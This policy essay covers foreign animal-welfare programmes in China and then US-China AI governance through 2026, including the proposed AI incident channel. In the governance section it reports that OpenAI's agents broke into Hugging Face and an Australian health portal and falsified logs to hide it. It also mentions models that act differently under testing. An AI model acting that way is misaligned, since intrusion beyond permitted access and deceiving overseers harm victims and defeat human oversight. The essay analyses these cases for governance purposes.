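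A farm must meet basic welfare and food safety requirements to win. It earns up to five stars for going further, for example by never confining sows, giving pigs bedding, or not docking tails or clipping teeth. Compassion in World Farming also awards stars for practices a farm has not yet adopted but has committed to adopt within five years.

In November 2015 the charity said that nearly 1 million pigs a year were "set to benefit" from the winners' policies. That is about one in 700 of the pigs China slaughters. The figure counts the pigs that the policies covered, not pigs that an inspector had found living in better conditions. By 2019 the programme included other animals. The Poultry Site's *Chinese pig and poultry producers recognised at Good Farm Animal Welfare Awards* (2019) reports that 15 Chinese companies won 17 awards that year, "set to benefit" over 10 million animals annually.

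The organisers assessed entrants before choosing the first winners, but those assessments could not show whether winners later kept their promises. Repeat visits to the 13 farms from 2014 would show how many stopped using sow stalls, which are crates too narrow for a pregnant sow to turn round in.

The awards may still have helped producers find customers, which would give them a reason to keep sows out of stalls after winning. WATTAgNet, a news site for the livestock industry, reports that ICCAW was connecting producers of higher-welfare pork with shops and had signed up the online retailer SFbest.

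### Training in humane slaughter

Humane slaughter mainly means handling animals calmly and making them unconscious before killing them. Slaughterhouses have a commercial reason to learn this, because stress before death lowers the quality of pork. 80,000 Hours describes World Animal Protection's slaughter programme in China as well established. The Humane Slaughter Association, a British charity, publishes translations of its guides in Chinese farming magazines.

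80,000 Hours does not say how many workers were trained or how many slaughterhouses were reached. Even large numbers would not prove that animals suffered less. Auditors could test that fairly cheaply by checking before the training, and again a year after it, how many animals are still conscious after stunning.

### Cage-free purchasing pledges

A cage-free pledge is a food company's promise to buy eggs only from hens kept outside cages, usually by a set date. Lever China, a consultancy, helps Chinese companies make these pledges. Its programme director said in FeedNavigator's *Hard-boiled commitment* (2024) that the number of companies in China with a pledge had grown from 50 to nearly 150 in three years.

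More large companies have joined since. BakeryandSnacks' *China cage-free eggs crusade gets buy-in from major retailer Ole Supermarket* (2025) reports that Ole will change its sourcing over the next decade. Yurun, one of China's largest meat suppliers, has promised to use only cage-free eggs and chicken by 2035, according to Food Ingredients First's *China’s evolving food standards*. The bakery chain Willnice set an earlier deadline of 2027.

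Lever China expected the existing pledges, from nearly 150 companies, to raise demand for cage-free eggs by at least 1.8 billion a year. That is about 0.3% of China's 2025 output, which was roughly 580 billion eggs if an egg weighs about 60 grams. The pledges could still move millions of hens out of cages if the companies buy the eggs.

Published figures on whether companies keep their pledges are hard to apply to China. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition against cages, found that companies had fulfilled 86% of the Asian pledges due by 2024, according to Ethical Marketing News' *New Report*. Yang and colleagues cite another tracker, EggTrack, which put conversion at 55% in the Asia-Pacific region and 80% in Europe. The alliance's percentage leaves out pledges that are not yet due, such as Yurun's. EggTrack's regional figure includes Australia and New Zealand, where the five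 leading companies made their progress, as Compassion in World Farming's *APAC Spotlight* (2025) shows. Yang and colleagues describe progress in China as slow and say that few companies there have kept their pledges.

Some companies may not know whether they have kept their cage-free pledges. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* summarises a small interview study in which many hotel companies had no system for tracking cage-free eggs across all their hotels, particularly outside the United States and the European Union. Faunalytics is an American non-profit that provides research to animal advocates.

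### Why producers hesitate

Yang and colleagues interviewed 15 large egg producers by telephone between March and July 2021. Four used only cages, six used only cage-free systems and five used both. The cage producers were mostly unaware that food companies had made pledges. One large company had considered keeping millions of hens in aviaries (barns with several levels) but dropped the plan because the expected profit was too low. Another producer had built a cage-free farm but was selling most of its eggs at the price of caged ones.

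Producers also had trouble finding managers with aviary experience and finding land, since Chinese policy reserves arable land for crops. One producer found that the ventilation design of his imported equipment did not suit the local climate.

The interviews are five years old, and some participants knew the researchers as animal welfare advocates, which might have made their answers more favourable to cage-free farming. Even so, several cage producers said flatly that they had no plans to change. Yang and colleagues conclude that in the short term, long-term orders from food companies and trustworthy certification would help more than teaching cage producers about welfare. This is also good advice for foreign charities, because a barn for 100,000 hens is a large investment and a bank will not finance one based on a company's promise to buy eggs in 2035.

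### Standards and certification

Because "cage-free" has no legal definition, anyone can sell caged eggs as cage-free. Honest producers complained to Yang and colleagues about competitors doing this. Sellers also use traditional-sounding names that nobody checks, such as 土鸡蛋 (roughly "rustic eggs"), which suggest that the hens live in a farmyard.

The China Chain Store and Franchise Association is a state-affiliated trade group whose members include Walmart and Starbucks. It worked with egg producers, an animal health alliance and the certification company IQC to develop a cage-free standard, according to Poultry News. An American charity, Humane Farm Animal Care, also authorised IQC to develop its Certified Humane scheme in China.

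The Poultry Site's *Industry initiative to protect high standard of cage-free eggs in China* explains how IQC guards against fraud. IQC prints traceability codes for the egg boxes and gives each farm only as many as its capacity justifies. A certified farm that can produce 30 million eggs a year would run out of codes if it bought another 20 million eggs from caged hens to sell under its own label. The codes would not reveal a farm that put its own hens back in cages after the inspection, so the scheme also depends on repeat audits.

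Certification has the best evidence of checks on farms of any method, but it started very small. The Poultry Site's *Chinese cage-free egg industry in early stages but advancing with standardization* reports that six certified farms produced 19 million eggs in 2021, about one in 30,000 laid in China. Yang and colleagues put the number of certified farms in the dozens. Most producers they interviewed in 2021 did not know about the schemes or did not trust them, but a different team found in 2022 and 2023 that most of its interviewees had certificates. The schemes may have spread in between, or the second team may have spoken to more committed farmers.

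### Alternative proteins

Replacing pork or chicken with plant-based meat would avoid the problem of inspecting farms. The Good Food Institute, an American non-profit that promotes alternatives to animal products, advised Good Growth on a study of what Chinese consumers think of newer plant-based meats. Good Growth found few strong reasons for them to switch, since they seemed less motivated than Europeans by climate change or factory farming, and tofu is cheap and familiar in China. It therefore expected companies to do better with products aimed at particular groups than with a single product for everyone.

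Other foreign groups have tried to persuade people to eat less meat. WildAid ran campaigns with celebrities and donated advertising, and Green Monday, a Hong Kong group, tried out a pledge to eat plant-based food on Mondays. 80,000 Hours lists both projects but does not say how many meals they changed. Chinese output of pork, beef, mutton and poultry still grew by 4.2% in 2025 and passed 100 million tonnes for the first time.

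Western reports have sometimes suggested that the Chinese government already supported the advocates' goals. *The Guardian* wrote in 2016 that China planned to halve its meat consumption by 2030. According to Surge's *China Vegan Society*, Chinese vegan advocates tried to confirm this but could not. The new dietary guidelines had instead raised the recommended daily maximum for animal protein foods from 225 to 250 grams.

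### Working without confrontation

Western campaigners often win cage-free pledges by publicly embarrassing companies. According to Faunalytics' *Asian Farmed Animal Advocacy Organizations Are Critical Yet Under-Resourced*, advocates in much of Asia have less freedom to criticise companies and governments. In China, foreign groups offer awards and advice instead, and often work through bodies that officials already accept. World Animal Protection has its own registered office but also named ICCAW and the Chinese Veterinary Medical Association as partners for its work on pigs.

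This has kept the programmes going for over a decade. The drawback is that a charity has little leverage over a company that ignores its pledge, and a partner with government backing is unlikely to campaign publicly against a large Chinese employer.

### Welfare as food safety

Foreign groups and their partners also present welfare as a way to make food safer and better. BakeryandSnacks attributes retailers' interest in cage-free farming partly to Chinese consumers' memories of scandals over melamine and antibiotics in eggs. The Pig Site's *China Making Progress in Welfare in Pig Production* (2015) reports that the head of Compassion in World Farming linked industrial pig farming in China to pollution, disease and the overuse of antibiotics. Yurun's sales director described its pledge as a way to give customers "safer, healthier, and more trustworthy products". Access to export markets is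 a weaker argument for pork and eggs, because Chinese producers sell nearly all of both at home.

Surveys suggest that the food safety argument appeals to the Chinese public. A study in *PLOS ONE* (You et al., 2014) used 6,006 questionnaires collected in China. About two-thirds of respondents had never heard of "animal welfare", yet 73% agreed that people should improve conditions for pigs and poultry for the sake of food safety. More than half were at least somewhat willing to pay extra for higher-welfare products. However, people often say this in surveys and then buy cheaper products, and the results are now 12 years old.

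Faunalytics' *Chinese Consumers’ Attitudes Toward Animal Welfare* reports on focus groups that Good Growth led in 2022 with participants including mothers, grandparents and students. Participants who bought higher-welfare food did so mainly for quality and safety. The Chinese term for animal welfare, 动物福利, confused some participants because 福利 also means welfare payments or perks, and a few imagined cattle getting massages. After watching a short video, most participants responded well to the idea. Focus groups cannot show how common a view is, and nobody checked what the participants bought later.

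The focus groups also contradicted some of what Chinese advocates had told Good Growth. Several advocates thought the public saw animal welfare as a Western idea, and one spoke of a "foreign conspiracy". Few participants saw it that way, particularly when the examples came from China. Grandparents, whom advocates had considered a poor audience, were willing to try higher-welfare food.

It is less clear whether the safety argument changes how animals live. It has helped win pledges, and a pledge to buy cage-free eggs specifies a change in housing. But a shopper who cares only about safety has no reason to prefer a cage-free egg to a clean egg from a caged hen, and usually can't tell them apart. A seller can therefore charge the higher price by relabelling eggs from caged hens. The argument helps hens much more when an independent body inspects the farm.

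It also depends on cage-free eggs being safer. World Bakers' *Willnice Becomes First Major Chinese Bakery Chain to Commit Sourcing 100% Cage-Free* cites European research for the claim that cage-free farms have up to 25 times less contamination with key strains of salmonella. Yang and colleagues list hygiene and disease control among the advantages of conventional cages, and one of their interviewees found it harder to vaccinate uncaged hens. Both can be true, since salmonella is only one of many infections. But if a cage-free brand caused an outbreak, a campaign based on safety would lose its main argument, though the outbreak would not weaken the case for letting hens nest and perch.

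### Foreign grants and what they miss

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has paid for much of this work. It gave World Animal Protection $500,000 for pilot pig farms and related work in China, according to World Animal Protection's *Open Philanthropy grant will help us improve millions of pigs’ lives*. The Rooftop's *Grant set to improve farm animal welfare* (2019) reported a later grant of $1.2 million for work on chickens and pigs in China up to February 2021.

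Many of Open Philanthropy's other grants cover several countries, so the totals don't show China's share. In 2017 it gave Humane Society International $1.36 million for five projects, mainly in East Asia. Compassion in World Farming received $1.39 million for Asia in November 2020, according to Open Philanthropy's *Compassion in World Farming — Farm Animal Welfare in Asia*. The consultancy Global Food Partners received $4 million in 2023 to help companies across Asia carry out their cage-free pledges, which few companies in China have done. Good Ventures' *Compassion in World Farming — Farm Animal Welfare in Asia and Latin America* lists a May 2025 grant of $663,499 over two years for cage-free and broiler chicken work in both regions.

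Asia has over 40% of the world's farmed land animals, but Good Growth estimates that Asian advocates receive only about 7% of the world's funding for animal advocacy. It also describes funders who want to support projects in Asia but cannot find suitable ones, and local advocates who struggle to reach foreign donors. Faunalytics' *Growing A Community* draws on interviews with 15 people who work to protect farmed animals in China. They described a small community with few ways to build its skills, a public that knows little about the subject, and a difficult environment for non-profits.

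The sharpest criticism of foreign groups comes from Good Growth rather than from named Chinese advocates, who have reason to be careful about offending donors. It says that some foreign groups did too little research and so made mistakes in China that could harm the whole field for years, while others repeat existing research. Most organisations that plan to enter Asia commission their own introductory study and interview the same few people again, and the results rarely appear in Chinese or on platforms such as WeChat. Good Growth sells research, so it benefits when funders want more of it, but it admits that one of its own reports closely resembled another group's from the same year.

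Funders could also pay an independent team to visit a random sample of award winners, certified farms and suppliers of companies with pledges, and to publish the animals' living conditions. These inspections would cost far less than $4 million, and donors would learn more from them than from another round of interviews with the same advocates.

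## From expert contact to agreements between governments

A funder can send inspectors to farms that agree to admit them, but only a government can order an AI company to report an accident or assure a foreign government that the accident was not an attack. Since 2023, Chinese and Western governments have met at AI safety summits and founded institutes, and in September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for AI emergencies. Experts had called for some of these steps, but officials decided which ideas to use and who would carry them out.

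### Bletchley and Geneva

In November 2023 Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, calls the invitation politically difficult but correct. China, the United States, Britain, the European Union and 25 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for a global approach to AI's opportunities and risks but did not commit them to any particular safety measure. The main effect in China may have been to make AI safety a respectable subject, since Chinese leaders have repeatedly praised the summit.

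Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, wanted Britain to go further and take up the proposals that the IDAIS scientists had made in Venice a month earlier. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed on a first step towards preparing for AI emergencies, but not on the scientists' other proposals.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans had come mainly to discuss the risks of advanced AI. A foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese delegation, which used part of the meeting to protest against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under President Biden. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter, credits the talks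 with the two presidents' statement on nuclear weapons that November, though expert dialogues may have helped too.

### CnAISDA and its American counterpart

China launched CnAISDA, its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. The Bletchley summit and the founding of the British and American institutes gave these scientists and their allies an argument for a Chinese body that could take part in such meetings. CnAISDA's leading figures include the former vice minister Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Fu and Yao also lead expert dialogues with Western scientists, so CnAISDA is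 a fairly clear case of a government taking up what its experts had started.

The Chinese name means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which describes this group of existing institutions better than the English one. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the same ministry as the think tank CAICT. The center coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry association, and also works for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that its role may be to provide administrative support or to advocate for industrial development.

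Dealings with American officials could be awkward, because another CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the Entity List. In June 2025 CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad, and it showed few signs of testing models itself, although some of its members do. Its leaders said they had the government's support. Singer and colleagues found this credible, but the exact relationship was unclear. They thought the government had probably backed CnAISDA mostly to gain a place in international discussions.

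The American institute, by contrast, could test models, but its future was uncertain. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". It is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the Entity List.

China does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. CnAISDA was built from existing organisations, but that does not explain China's absence, because Canada and France also built their institutes from existing organisations and are members.

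### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026 China launched an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier, and Beijing presents it as a way to give developing countries a share in AI and a say in its rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University similarly wrote in May 2026 that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. China's foreign ministry also wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

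According to Xiao, some in American policy circles see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. Both interpretations could be right. China is outside the network of safety institutes, as are many developing countries, so it has good reason to build an organisation where it sets the agenda. Under either interpretation, it remains unclear whether WAICO will work on catastrophic risk.

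### The agreements of May and September 2026

Chinese experts asked for new government talks before the US and Chinese presidents agreed to them. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two governments then announced an AI dialogue.

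Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that talks could start within four to eight weeks. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the agenda. China's ambassador in Washington had suggested a broader aim, saying the two sides should "check brakes before setting off".

The first exchange took place only in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports.

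The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it continued to use "artificial intelligence".

On 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao had proposed a way to communicate about AI incidents. She also suggested exchanges on model testing, joint or parallel scenario exercises, and talks on terminology. The governments adopted the first idea four months later, but this is weak evidence that they took it from her. OpenAI's agents had broken into the American platform Hugging Face in July, which gave officials a good reason to think of an emergency channel themselves. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre*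 (2026) reports that the two sides had already discussed notifying each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security.

On both sides, economic officials were in charge of the talks on AI, rather than CnAISDA and the American testing centre. This gives AI a place in meetings that both presidents care about, but it also means that a quarrel over tariffs could stop the talks.

### The Shenzhen understanding

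On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that a new dialogue had begun and that the channel would let each side promptly warn the other. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This was more specific than anything in the September announcements.

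Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. Xiao had asked both governments to avoid imposing new restrictions just before talks. This time the restrictions did not stop the presidents from meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Rediff (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí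 rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding covers far more than the written 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is an interview with one American official. His two phrases also differ in scope. Involving a human in "any" military decision would affect air defences that must react within seconds, while a rule for "major" actions might not. It is also unclear how much a human would have to do. A commander might approve each strike, or approve a whole operation and let software choose the targets. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

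### Whether the first formal round took place

China's commerce ministry called the September exchange the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so the November meeting would be the second. Yeni Şafak, however, calls the November meeting the first. The September exchange led to the agreement on a channel and a promise to meet again. A Chinese participant told Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two sides would deal with specific problems in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

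United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round. On 24 November, an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business publication Caixin still described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the round took place as planned or what, if anything, it produced.

### What an incident channel needs

The September agreement left most of the channel's design open. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

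A government cannot warn others about an incident it does not know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that China and the United States would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents. China already does this to some extent, but the United States has no comprehensive federal rule. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, which is too long in an emergency.

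Even under a strict rule, a company cannot report what it does not yet know. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. According to VOA, the agents had falsified logs to try to hide their activity. If the agents had attacked a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have waited a week for an explanation.

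The two governments also need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal would have met Triolo's test, but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warnings, but officials who receive trivial messages every week may stop treating notifications as urgent.

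Yuyuan Tantian proposes that the two sides first agree on grades of risk, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then set deadlines for notification, decide what information to share and set consequences for failing to report. The last step is ambitious because each government would have to accept a penalty if it failed to report.

Someone also has to answer the call, and Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later become a more formal crisis system. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would want news of an incident that affected nuclear command systems to reach both countries' leaders quickly. Most other incidents would need engineers who can read an agent's records. Triolo suggests placing dedicated technical staff in existing safety institutes or new regulators. CnAISDA has no staff of its own, so one of its members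 or a ministry would probably have to provide these people.

The hardest part may be protecting secrets. A useful warning might name the software flaw that an agent had exploited, but the country receiving it could use the same flaw for spying. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods if the two sides protect sensitive information well. Chan proposes "selective sharing", in which the governments start with limited information, some of it already public, and share more over time. This avoids a long negotiation over disclosure, though public information will rarely be enough in the first hours of a crisis.

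### Why a warning needs evidence

In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

An invented example shows why a message alone would not be enough. Suppose a rival's AI agents break in 200 times, 100 times by accident and 100 times deliberately. The rival reports 95 of the accidents through the channel, but it also reports 60 of the deliberate attacks as accidents, because a false apology is easy to make. The victim receives 155 messages, of which 60 are lies, so a message reduces the chance that a break-in was deliberate only from 50% to about 39%.

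Now suppose that each message has to include technical records that are hard to fake, and that the rival can produce convincing ones for only 10 of its deliberate attacks. The victim then receives 105 convincing messages, of which 10 are lies, so the chance that a convincing message conceals a deliberate attack falls below 10%. The real numbers are unknown, but the channel would clearly be far more useful with good evidence. But good evidence also reveals more about the sender's systems, so convincing the other side conflicts with protecting secrets.

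### What outside organisations could supply

Xiao uses the term "expertise-authority gap" to describe how outside experts have the knowledge while officials have the power. Work on the incident channel could be divided as follows.

| Part of the channel | What governments have to do | What outside organisations could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting | Require companies to report | A common report form in Chinese and English |
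| Threshold | Decide which incidents to notify | A scale of severity, tried out on published incidents |
| Contact points | Name the responsible officials | Exercises to find out where messages get stuck |
| Technical staff | Hire them and give them access | Specialists whom officials can call in a crisis |
| Protection of secrets | Decide what to release | Ways to show the cause without exposing the whole system |

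Some of this work has already begun. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened. A Chinese institute could use such public reports to practise classifying incidents without access to confidential information. The scenario exercises from the expert dialogues could also help with military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war, and that this work should be done before terrible harm occurs.

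Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes technical exchanges on two problems that neither country has solved: how to measure the risk of losing control of a model, and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), which reports on a Brookings discussion in October, he argues that such exchanges could improve safety without binding either country to restrain its AI development.

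An outside organisation such as METR still could not investigate a Chinese company without permission from the company and probably the authorities. Chan thinks the government dialogue matters even if it is modest, because it gives people in China a "green light from the top" to discuss these subjects. That could help Chinese researchers who now fear that meeting Americans might damage their careers.

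### How much more is attainable

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. In his view, the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to give anything away. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a model for these talks. He told the Brookings audience that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He would rather discuss standards, principles and guidelines.

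Supporters of dialogue mostly accept this. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Sheehan hopes for something between cooperation and unrestrained competition. Sisson replies to the sceptics that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the easiest place to start is a conversation about how each side sees the risks. McGuire himself thinks talks could help both governments understand advanced AI and build some confidence.

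The narrowing gap between the two countries in AI could make even this harder. Chan argues that Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him room to approve the talks. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily, the best Chinese models were about 15% behind their American rivals on benchmarks earlier in 2026, and about 3% behind by October. Benchmarks are a rough measure, but if Trump came to believe the lead had shrunk that much, Chan's reason for optimism would weaken.

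An agreement to slow AI development looks out of reach for now. Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. A few weeks later, Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected a new call for more caution from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development came first, though he would restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals.

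Both sides could report incidents without giving up that position. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested at the same forum treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Airlines can report near misses without having to stop flying. McGuire may be right that the two governments will agree on little more, but they have yet to say publicly who would respond to messages on the channel or what would make them use it. They could settle both questions without more trust than they have now.
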